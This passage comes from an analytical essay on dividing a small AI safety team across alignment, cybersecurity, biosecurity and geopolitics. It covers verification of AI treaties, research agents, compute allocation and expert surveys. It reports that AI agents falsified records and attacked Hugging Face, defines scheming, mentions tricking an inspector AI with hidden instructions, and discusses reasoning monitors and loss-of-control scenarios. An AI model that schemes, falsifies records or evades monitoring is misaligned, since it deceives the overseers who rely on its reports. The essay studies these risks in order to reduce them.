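The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Somebody has to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that analysts still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war. A small team could write those scenarios, with a plan for the first hours of each.

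Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. If he's right, more research won't produce a treaty soon, but it could produce plans for diplomats to use at the leaders' next meeting, expected in December, or after a frightening incident.

Researchers who want an agreement also disagree about chip restrictions. The Institute for Progress supports tighter ones because a longer American lead would provide more time and more leverage in negotiations. But China threatened to retaliate against the November restrictions, and a country that feels shut out may trust a proposed agreement less. Researchers on the two sides of this question will probably recommend opposite policies, and some of the team's geopolitics work may well cancel out somebody else's.

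### Agreements that both sides can check

A promise to limit AI training is worth little if a rival can break it secretly. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, and the American government ran a research programme, Project Vela, to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Without similar ways to verify limits on AI training, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or close whole data centres.

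The Institute for Progress describes four methods that researchers are working on, none of them mature:

- Meters record how much power a data centre draws. Training usually causes large, coordinated peaks, whereas running a finished model draws power more evenly. An operator could try to disguise one as the other, though perhaps at considerable cost.
- Chips report securely on the code they are running. Some can already do this to a limited extent.
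- Inspectors have a small sample of computing jobs run again to check that the results match what the operator declared.
- An AI system that both sides trust reads the operator's secrets, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The operator might try to trick it with hidden instructions.

Spot checks are much more likely to detect forbidden work when it is spread over many jobs. If inspectors rerun a random 1% of jobs and an operator has spread forbidden work over 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With only 10 forbidden jobs, the chance falls to about 10%. Both figures assume that the operator declares every data centre. Finding undeclared ones, using satellite images and records of chip sales, is a task for intelligence agencies, and a team of 20 civilians can contribute little to it.

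By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. Chaver estimated 20 to 30. Five more people would therefore enlarge the field by 10% to 25%. They would need partners to build prototypes, because a suitable cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. Some tasks, such as using power readings to work out what a data centre is doing, require much less equipment.

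The Institute for Progress wants industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium that would fund this work. The institute proposes a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. It also recommends building a complete data centre whose activity outsiders can verify.

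The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write shared guidelines for the risks of automated AI research, and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. American and Chinese companies both signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which is a modest precedent. The guidelines would be much easier to draft with the help of someone who knows what a power meter can detect. An independent institute might have an advantage, because the Institute for Progress concedes that American government involvement could make other countries trust the technology less.

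Other countries also matter, partly because American and Chinese developers both use data centres abroad. Many governments have joined rival groups, the American-led Pax Silica or the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* notes that Australia belongs to Pax Silica but has agreed to its own dialogue with China on AI safety. A team outside the United States and China could find a government like Australia's easier to reach than Washington or Beijing.

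### Preventing AI-enabled human takeover

A verified agreement between states wouldn't necessarily protect people from their own government or from an AI company. If a company automates its research, its internal models may become far more capable than those available to the public. The Institute for Progress warns that this gap could concentrate economic power in the company or give it an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. It calls the risk speculative but notes that companies have abused smaller advantages. Its examples include the United Fruit Company, which it says used lobbying and public relations to orchestrate a coup in Guatemala in the 1950s.

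Leaders in AI safety tend to favour more work on governance and takeover. Researchers can, for example, draft legislative text. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

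These rules would make it harder for a company to conceal a dangerous internal model. They would do much less to stop a president from seizing power, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. A researcher could draft an amendment that also sends the reports to both parties' members on a congressional committee. Another useful measure, which the Institute for Progress supports, would require companies to publish the principles they train a model to follow. Outsiders could then see whose orders the model is supposed to refuse, but they would still need a way to check that the company had trained it as described.

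Measures against takeover can conflict with measures against races. A strong agency that can halt training would make an international limit easier to enforce, but a government that wanted to stay in power could use the same agency against its opponents. The Institute for Progress tries to avoid this by rejecting measures that set up regulatory systems that someone is likely to misuse. A director who hires for both kinds of work should have the two groups read each other's drafts.

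### Openings in the new US Congress

The American elections of November 2026 increased demand for draft laws. According to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of 100 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

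Wiblin thinks four routes are open despite the veto. Congress can pass measures that already have wide support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft. It can attach other measures to bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence budget. The Senate can reject nominees, and both houses can question companies under oath. A research team could write questions for a hearing, or make the case for raising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget from about $10 million a year to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends.

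Wiblin doubts that these routes will be enough, and expects that winning over Trump or a veto-proof majority would take another shock as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Many legislators who know little about AI would then have to act quickly under public pressure, so he wants people to draft good laws now. This is a strong argument for having a few people ready, but a weaker one for a large permanent group, since the shock may never come or the drafted laws may not fit it.

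### The shortage of money for safety research in China

Most of this work takes place in Western countries, but any agreement would also depend on Chinese experts who understand the risks and can advise their government. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, argues that these experts lack funding more than interest. Its author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time but could find almost no jobs. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety totals $250–600 million a year, while independent Chinese groups have "basically no money".

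Donations are part of the explanation. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese money came from companies and went to established causes such as health and education. Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap, because a 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the years after the law passed, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% from within China.

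The state therefore leads safety work in China. State institutes do serious research, but most focus mainly on other work, including training more capable models. They also offer few places for young researchers with unfashionable ideas.

The value of an additional researcher can therefore differ greatly between countries. Suppose that 100 people in the West and 10 in China work on equally important versions of the same problem. With logarithmic returns, the next researcher is worth ten times as much in China. If political and legal limits made that person only 30% as productive, they would still be worth three times as much as the next researcher in the West. This reasoning applies best to work that has to happen inside a country, such as advising its officials, and poorly to technical alignment, because developers in China can use research published elsewhere.

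A Western team probably can't open a Beijing office with 20 people, but it could reserve one or two positions for researchers who know China's institutions and read Chinese. The difference in funding may also grow, as ChinaTalk predicts that Western funding will exceed $1 billion by next year as employees of AI companies become rich.

### Whether a small team would have any influence

Another five researchers would add little to general analysis of Chinese politics or nuclear strategy, because foreign ministries, armies and intelligence agencies already employ many people to study rival powers. They would add more to work on verification, where the Institute for Progress finds that no organisation is responsible for having the technology ready in time.

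As in cybersecurity, a narrower definition of the field changes the split. If only 10 of the 20 outsiders in the illustrative example work on relevant problems, the best split becomes 0/0/5/15. If those 10 address only half the risk, geopolitics gets about six people.

Another objection is that officials listen to people they know, whatever the research finds. Governance institutes partly agree. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the US Senate and the AI Security Institute among the places where alumni of its programmes now work, and plans a larger presence in Washington. But officials still need ideas to propose, and the idea of verifying where chips are went from a small research group to a White House plan. The illustrative team should therefore fill one of its geopolitics posts with someone who has worked in a legislature or on a negotiation. If the director can't find such a person,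 geopolitics should get less weight.

Results are also hard to measure. If the United States and China are still at peace in ten years, nobody will know how much an incident channel contributed. A director can check intermediate results, such as whether a bill uses the team's wording, but a government can adopt a text that changes nothing. Verification is the easiest part to test, since the team can pay people to cheat and see whether they get caught. This is a reason to start with verification, but not a reason to think it reduces risk more than a crisis plan does.

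### When advocacy provokes opponents

More effort could even make things worse. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries about what will happen when AI company employees become rich from stock-market listings and spend their money on politics. Only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive it. He argues that if large sums go visibly to a narrow set of groups, they will arouse suspicion and strengthen the opposition. Heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

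Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would turn the strongest state laws on advanced AI into a national law but override many other state laws in exchange. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises its plan for outside auditors, who would judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate, although the bill couldn't force the company to follow their advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht fears that other politicians will conclude that offering a compromise on AI gets them attacked.

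He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway, so the case is weak evidence that advocacy money has lost the field a law. The general warning that advocacy can backfire still matters to a director, because the formula for marginal value, w/(r + x), is always positive and so can't represent work that does harm. Suppose, as an illustration, that a campaign has a 60% chance of reducing risk by one unit and a 25% chance of increasing it by two. Its expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, a sixth of what the director would calculate by ignoring the possible backlash.

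Leicht recommends more organisations with different political views, funded by different donors. He warns much more about campaigns than about research, and a team that tests power meters is unlikely to anger anyone. A team that drafts laws runs a greater risk, especially if its main donor also pays for attack advertisements. It can reduce that risk by offering the same drafts to both parties and turning down money that would tie it to a campaign.

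## The case for delegating to research agents first

Supporters of an agents-first approach want to raise the output of the 20 researchers before dividing it among the four risk areas, while those who argue for each area take that output as given. Under the agents-first approach, the researchers would build research agents, learn to direct them and check their work, and then use them in all four areas.

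Delegating to research agents could raise the team's benefit much more than moving people between fields. In the illustrative example, going from an even split to the best one raises the benefit from 3.94 units to 4.16. If only this team had agents and they doubled everyone's output, the best split would yield about 7.2 units.

### Building the helpers before solving the problem

Carlsmith makes this case for alignment in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two ways to reach a superintelligence that people can trust. Humans could do all the research themselves, or first build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then work with those systems on the rest. Building these systems should be possible whenever the humans-only route is, because anyone able to make a superintelligence safe could also make a weaker system safe.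 It may also be much easier than completing the research without them.

AI companies already expect to reach stronger systems by automating their own research step by step. If agents speed up that work while safety still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, those researchers will probably run out of time. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith ranked automated alignment research above every other use of AI for safety.

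He would start with experimental work, because people are fairly good at judging it. A researcher can repeat an experiment or test its predictions on new data. Philosophy and long-range forecasting can't be checked this way, and experts still disagree about them. Some alignment questions have the same problem, such as whether varied evidence shows that a system is safe. But much alignment research consists of experiments that are quick to run, because researchers can alter a model and look inside it at will.

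Agents that do good experimental work could then help people judge other kinds of work. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about whether skill at the easier levels will carry over to level 3. They could also leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Agents could run and refine many such tests.

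Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, extends the argument to the other areas. Its examples include tools that improve information security, systems that detect a spreading virus early, automated negotiation, and AI inspectors that check compliance with a treaty without leaking secrets. Companies will build whatever customers want soon after it becomes feasible, so a safety team can't make most tools arrive many years sooner. But a few months may be enough if a defence then arrives before the attack it protects against.

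Forethought suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and more than half could sensibly do so later. That would be six people in a team of 20. They needn't all be engineers. Some could collect examples of good research, including the notes and drafts that papers leave out, for future agents to learn from. Others could write tests of an agent's work or persuade a health agency to prepare to use one.

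OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met an earlier target, an agent that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had given the dates for both targets on a livestream in 2025, as The Information reported at the time. Meeting the first target on time makes the second more believable, but going from well-defined tasks to choosing what to study is a large step. OpenAI also concedes that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement.

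### How much more one person can produce

Take a project that would fill one day for a researcher without agents. The researcher delegates a share f of the work and does the remaining 1 − f alone. If the agents work s times as fast as a person, their part takes f/s of a day. Checking it takes the researcher a further v of a day. The whole project now takes (1 − f) + f/s + v of a day, so the multiplier, the number of times more useful research the person produces, is

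1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + v)

With illustrative values of f = 0.8, s = 10 and v = 0.1, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.38 of a day and the multiplier is 2.6. If f is instead 0.3, with the same s, the project takes 0.73 of a day even without checking, and the multiplier is only 1.4.

Agents ten times as fast as a person therefore make a researcher who delegates 80% of the work only 2.6 times as productive. Even if the agents finished instantly, the researcher would still spend 0.3 of a day working and checking, so the multiplier couldn't exceed 3.3. Separately, doubling the agents' speed raises the multiplier from 2.6 to 2.9, halving the checking time raises it to 3.0, and delegating 90% of the work raises it to 3.4. OpenAI expects a similar pattern, in which the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and slow progress.

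Checking can also cancel the gain. In the first example, a researcher who needed 0.72 of a day to check the agents' work would save no time.

Hours of agent work are a poor guide to the multiplier. OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people delegate, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

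The multiplier will probably differ between areas. In cybersecurity, an agent can often test its own answer by running it, so people can delegate a lot of work and check it quickly. Carlsmith worries less about checking work in cybersecurity than in alignment. In biosecurity, an agent can plan an experiment but can't make cells grow faster. Much of the value in geopolitics comes from meetings with officials, who may not want to meet an agent. A multiplier of 2.6 might be reasonable for someone who tests software and 1.4 for someone who advises negotiators, though both are guesses.

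### How multipliers change the split

Whether people should move to the areas where agents help most depends on how fast returns fall and on who else has the agents. Suppose agents quadruple each person's output in alignment and cybersecurity but don't raise it in biosecurity or geopolitics. The table keeps the illustrative weights of 10 for alignment, 2 for cybersecurity, 3 for biosecurity and 5 for geopolitics.

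| Assumption | Split without agents | Split with agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic returns, no outside effort | 10/2/3/5 | 10/2/3/5 |
| Benefit rises as the square root of effort, no outside effort | 14.5/0.6/1.3/3.6 | 17.8/0.7/0.4/1.1 |
| Remaining harm falls as 1/effort, no outside effort | 7.4/3.3/4.1/5.2 | 5.1/2.3/5.5/7.1 |
| Logarithmic returns with outside effort, only the team has agents | 0/2/8/10 | about 16/4/0/0 |
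| Logarithmic returns with outside effort, everyone has agents | 0/2/8/10 | 0/2/8/10 |

Agents make each person four times as productive, but the area also gets four times as much work, so each additional piece of work is worth less. Under logarithmic returns, it is worth a quarter as much, which exactly cancels the productivity gain. An extra person is therefore worth the same as before, so nobody should move between areas.

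If benefit rises as the square root of effort, quadrupling each person's output halves the value of the next unit of work. An extra person is then worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 times as much as before, so people move towards alignment and cybersecurity. If the remaining harm instead falls as 1/effort, the next unit of work is worth a sixteenth as much. An extra person is then worth 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 as much as before, so people move away from those two fields.

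The square root may suit a young field with many open problems, while the 1/effort curve describes a job that people can nearly finish. If agents had already repaired almost every serious flaw in hospital software, more staff would have little left to do, so the director should send them to areas where agents help less.

Whether agents should change the split depends on whether outsiders have them too. If only the team has the agents, the 60 outsiders in alignment produce as much as 15 of the team's people would. The field is then effectively much less crowded, and about 16 of the 20 should join it. If the outsiders have the same agents, their output also quadruples, the field is as crowded as before, and the split stays at 0/2/8/10. Most research agents are, or soon will be, products that anyone can buy. A director should therefore move people because of agents only if the team has something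 others lack, such as its own tools, unusual data or access to an unreleased model.

An agents-first team might do more good by publishing its tools than by using them for its own research, unless the tools would also help attackers. If a tool raised the output of the 60 alignment researchers outside the team by a third, it would add as much alignment work as hiring 20 people.

### Computing power as a second scarce resource

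Agents need computing power, and a team that can't pay for it won't get the multiplier. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For 20 people over 250 working days, those rates come to about $3 million and $35 million a year. An independent institute might be able to afford the smaller sum.

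Safety research competes with other uses for an AI company's computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research that makes models more capable, and 5% for research that makes them safer. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts in every field. In this scenario, the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI during that period.

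Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month. A discovery that halves the danger does so for the whole period if researchers make it at the start. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development, so making the same discovery at the halfway point would still provide three quarters of the protection. Starting early also means customers lose less service for each percentage point taken from them, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

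Gan tests what the company could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the service they would otherwise get during the period. Giving safety a constant share of about 15% of the computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Front-loading the same sacrifice lowers it to 51%, with safety getting more than a third of the computing power at first and falling back to 5% by the halfway point. A simpler rule, which gives safety about 26% for the first 30% of capability development and 5% afterwards, lowers it to 52%.

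The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the initial chance is 25% instead, front-loading lowers it to 14%. In both cases, front-loading cuts the total danger over the period by about half. That result depends on safety research being quite productive. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a variant where it continues, a constant safety share leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The argument for acting early is therefore more useful than any of the percentages.

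Gan also asks who should give up the computing power. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. With the starting shares, it is better to take it from customers, provided they could use all the chips freed when capability research ends. If capability research gets more than about 64% of the computing power, it is better to take it from capability research. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and some safety work.

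The illustrative team can't decide how much computing power a company gives to safety, but it can prepare experiments worth running. Anthropic estimated, from rough labels covering one week in 2026, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If a company like that suddenly tripled the share, someone would need to know how to use the extra computing power. Restricting dangerous work doesn't automatically make more computing power available for safety. When OpenAI limited research on its Astra model in August 2026, computing use by similar models fell 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

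### Whether this is a plan or a hope

Critics mock the approach as getting AI systems to do people's alignment homework. A company that intends to build powerful AI anyway can use the approach as cover by calling it a safety plan. Carlsmith accepts that some companies may do this, but replies that people should judge the idea separately from its misuse. That is fair, but it doesn't help an outsider distinguish a company that has a plan from one that is just hoping its AI will be safe.

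Carlsmith's version has three demanding conditions. People need a way to judge the agents' research, and enough time, staff and computing power to use it. Carlsmith thinks slowing the development of stronger AI remains extremely important even if automation succeeds. People also have to deal with scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards its own goals while appearing to cooperate. He offers three possibilities: the first capable agents may not scheme, people may detect and prevent scheming, or they may get useful work from agents that do scheme. He finds the last frightening and would use it only temporarily, for research that people can check thoroughly.

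In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. The Hugging Face incident, where agents falsified records, makes that somewhat harder to assume. A director should ask any company with an agents-first strategy what its agents must demonstrate before it trusts their safety research, and what it will stop doing if they fail. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough, and it paused some training after the incident. But it named no specific test in its September post that an automated alignment researcher must pass.

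Present systems are far from doing the whole job. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes models that monitor other models' reasoning and agents that run safety audits, and places them on the first of four levels of automation proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At that level, humans write the procedure and AI carries out parts of it. A team can use such tools now without assuming that AI will reach the higher levels.

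### Agents that bring the danger closer

Research agents also speed up work on more capable AI. Suppose a danger is three years away at the present pace and agents make capability research 2.6 times as fast. The danger then arrives in about 14 months. By then, a safety researcher whom agents make 1.4 times as fast will have done the equivalent of 1.6 years of today's work, instead of three. In this illustration, agents leave the world less prepared unless they speed up safety research at least as much as capability research.

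A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capability research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because a company can ultimately measure its success in revenue and try again after a failure. Alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and a serious failure may leave no chance to try again. Carlsmith, who wrote the paper, shares much of this worry, but he expects companies to put a lot of effort into judging research in fields like biology, and some of their methods should work for alignment too.

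The objection is stronger against AI companies than against a team of 20. Companies will automate capability research whatever the team does, and they spend so much on it that Carlsmith expects a safety team's accidental contribution to be comparatively small. If the capability multiplier will be 2.6 anyway, raising the safety multiplier from 1.4 to 2.6 restores the amount of safety work done before the danger arrives to three years' worth.

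The team's choice of tools still matters. An improvement that makes agents better at every kind of research will help whoever has the most computers. A collection of carefully checked alignment studies, or a test for agents that monitor a treaty, has fewer other uses. Even protective tools can carry risks, and Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group gain power over everyone else.

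### Plausible errors

The agents could be honest and still mislead people. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to judge whether the next is safe. They assume that none of the agents is scheming, but they worry that a convincing, incorrect safety assessment will lead people to release a dangerous system. The four authors work at the AI Security Institute, which funds alignment research, so they are not hostile to the field.

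Human researchers make mistakes too, but agents' mistakes may be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest, as with reward hacking. Agents also make mistakes that few humans would. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested for scheming, and a reviewer might never think to check file names. Eventually, some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

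Combining the evidence is also risky. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if the same blind spot causes all the errors. Agents that share weights and training data are more likely than human colleagues to have the same blind spots. A safety assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct.

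In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and suffered little for it. In alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only after a company has released a system that nobody can stop. Carlsmith recounts a related point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. People concerned about AI could not settle in ten years whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about alignment, although both were honest humans. Judging the arguments of an AI system that might be lying should be harder.

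Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can test, then using it to improve their methods of judging the rest. In one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such methods are among the leading candidates but doubt that existing versions can correctly combine many related pieces of evidence. They also think that even routine experimental work involves judgements that are hard to check, such as how to interpret a model's behaviour or which behaviours to look for.

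This is a serious objection to letting agents decide whether a powerful system is safe. It is much weaker against using them to write code, search for software flaws or compare drafts of a treaty, where people can check the result and recover from an error. For alignment, it suggests that the team's best people should spend more time checking, even though this lowers the multiplier. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that people may instead check less, because early successes can easily make them complacent.

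### Waiting for better agents

If much better agents are coming, work that people do today may be a poor use of their time. Forethought accepts that some current projects will soon be obsolete and that it can make sense to leave them until agents can do them cheaply. But OpenAI's target date of March 2028 is 16 months after Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If he is right about the risk, a team that did nothing until then would lose almost half of the time available, and more if OpenAI misses its target.

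Gan's model gives a rough idea of how fast agents must improve to justify a delay. The company in the model should give safety a larger share, relative to customers, early on, unless a month of safety research becomes much more productive as AI advances. For this pattern to reverse in the main scenario, that productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the 18 months.

Building tools too early can also waste time. Suppose six of the 20 people spend a year building tools that raise everyone's multiplier from 1.4 to 2.6. During that year the other 14 produce 14 × 1.4 = 19.6 researcher-years, compared with 28 if all 20 had done research, so the team loses 8.4. Afterwards it produces 52 a year instead of 28 and makes up the loss in a little over four months. But if a company releases equally good tools on the day the team finishes, the team would have reached 52 a year anyway, and it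 never recovers the 8.4 researcher-years.

On these illustrative numbers, the six builders need to be at least four months ahead of the market. That is plausible for a tool that monitors data centres for treaty violations, because few customers want one. It is much less likely for a general coding agent, where Forethought thinks a safety team could gain only months or even weeks. The team can buy coding agents from companies and spend its own effort on preparing data, testing the agents on problems whose answers it already knows, and learning which tasks to hand over. The other 14 people should meanwhile do work that can't wait or that agents will be slow to learn, such as building relationships with officials and running long laboratory experiments.

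## What expert surveys say about the size and neglect of each risk

The arguments for the four areas differ first in how much weight they give each risk. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years will divide the team very differently from someone who thinks a takeover is remote, even if they agree about everything else. Nobody can estimate these risks by counting past extinctions, so most of the evidence comes from asking people. The answers depend heavily on who is asked, and on whether the question is how large a risk is or how much more work it needs.

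### The Summit on Existential Security

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports answers from 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and included only those who agreed to publication. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The mean was 34%, pulled up by nine people who answered 70% or more.

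A director can't use the 25% as a weight for alignment, because the question covered every cause and two quite different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another, whose answer is more relevant to geopolitics than to alignment, said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

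The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into each risk "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims at a good long-term future and not just survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

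The last figure, −0.14, is close to no preference. If individual answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the standard error for 59 people would be 1/√59 ≈ 0.13. That puts −0.14 about one standard error below zero, while the +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover is about six above zero.

Respondents also disagreed more than the small negative number suggests. The organisers asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. People with earlier dates also tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.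 Perhaps the date itself affects people's priorities, as it does in Cotton-Barratt's formula.

Respondents could then pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most deserved significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. About nine people (15%) chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

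One respondent wanted the field to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it soon. The same respondent thought those agencies were a more likely source of an authoritarian state, and wanted more work on that risk. The bioterrorism comment is about who else will do the work, so someone could agree with it and still think bioterrorism is the greater danger. Another respondent saw information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the way to avoid a takeover.

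### Who answered

Readers of the results objected that the organisers' choice of invitees had partly determined the outcome. One commenter estimated that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He added that the organisers' reading list included several widely read memos by prominent members of the community that promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority risk. On his account, the poll results partly reflect how persuasive those memos were.

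The organisers accepted that the event selects for people who worry about existential risk, and that some talks and popular memos stressed human takeover. But they had begun ordering memos by attendees' votes soon after opening the memo platform, and the memos on risks from aligned AI did well. They also thought, without complete data, that many people had filled in the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. This is a better reply to the charge that the event influenced people's answers than to the charge of selection, because people who had already reached the same view by reading one another would also vote for memos that expressed it.

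Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented.

Selection probably affects the forecast dates as well as the risk estimates, because people who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to choose a career in AI safety. One reader compared the Summit's answers with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Half of those researchers' median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120, while half of the Summit's dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036. The surveys used different definitions, and AI improved a great deal in the two years between them, but the reader attributed most of the gap to who was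 surveyed.

Larger or different samples don't fully solve the problem. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. AI researchers know how AI systems work but have no special knowledge of viruses or war. For escalation between states, a director might prefer the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, which surveyed 111 national security professionals, including military officers and nuclear policy specialists. But 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so few of them were new to the subject.

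### Why wanting more work is not a ranking of risks

In the illustrative example, the team's first recruit is worth more in geopolitics than in alignment. An attendee who agreed would ask for more work on geopolitics and less on alignment, while still giving alignment twice as much weight as geopolitics.

The request therefore sets only a lower limit on the weight given to geopolitics. In the example, geopolitics has a third as many outsiders as alignment, so anyone who would rather add a person to geopolitics must give it more than a third of alignment's weight, or about 3.3. Weights of 4 and 40 would produce the same answer. If only 10 of the 20 geopolitics outsiders do relevant work, the limit falls to about 1.7.

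Even that inference is uncertain, because the organisers did not say in the question whether the total was fixed. Attendees who imagined a fixed total could ask for more in one area only by taking something from another. Those who imagined a growing field could ask for more in every area, so even a zero from them would be a low rating. The commenter who raised this problem guessed that some attendees had made each assumption. Only answers that assume a fixed total are directly useful to a director with 20 people.

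Respondents also answered five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so some of those who wanted less work on misalignment may have since changed their minds.

### Three attempts to rank research

Other groups have asked about research projects instead of risks. *Expert Survey* (2025) collected ratings of technical research on AI safety and security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use them. In May 2026, researchers from universities, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety.

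| Exercise | Who took part | What they judged | What came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Expert Survey* | 53 experts | Importance and tractability of 105 technical research areas | Early warning and monitoring of AI risks |
| Gekker and colleagues | 14 workshop participants on importance, 7 other experts on effort | 68 projects in AI security | For importance, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage; for cost-effectiveness, a public collection of security guidance |
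| Singapore meeting | More than 100 people from 13 countries | Drafts of a shared list, without scores | No single item |

Experts in the 2025 survey rated tests for specific abilities, including whether a model can help with weapons, attack computers or deceive people, among the most promising work. These tests serve biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment, so the result is more useful for deciding whom to hire than for deciding which area they should work in.

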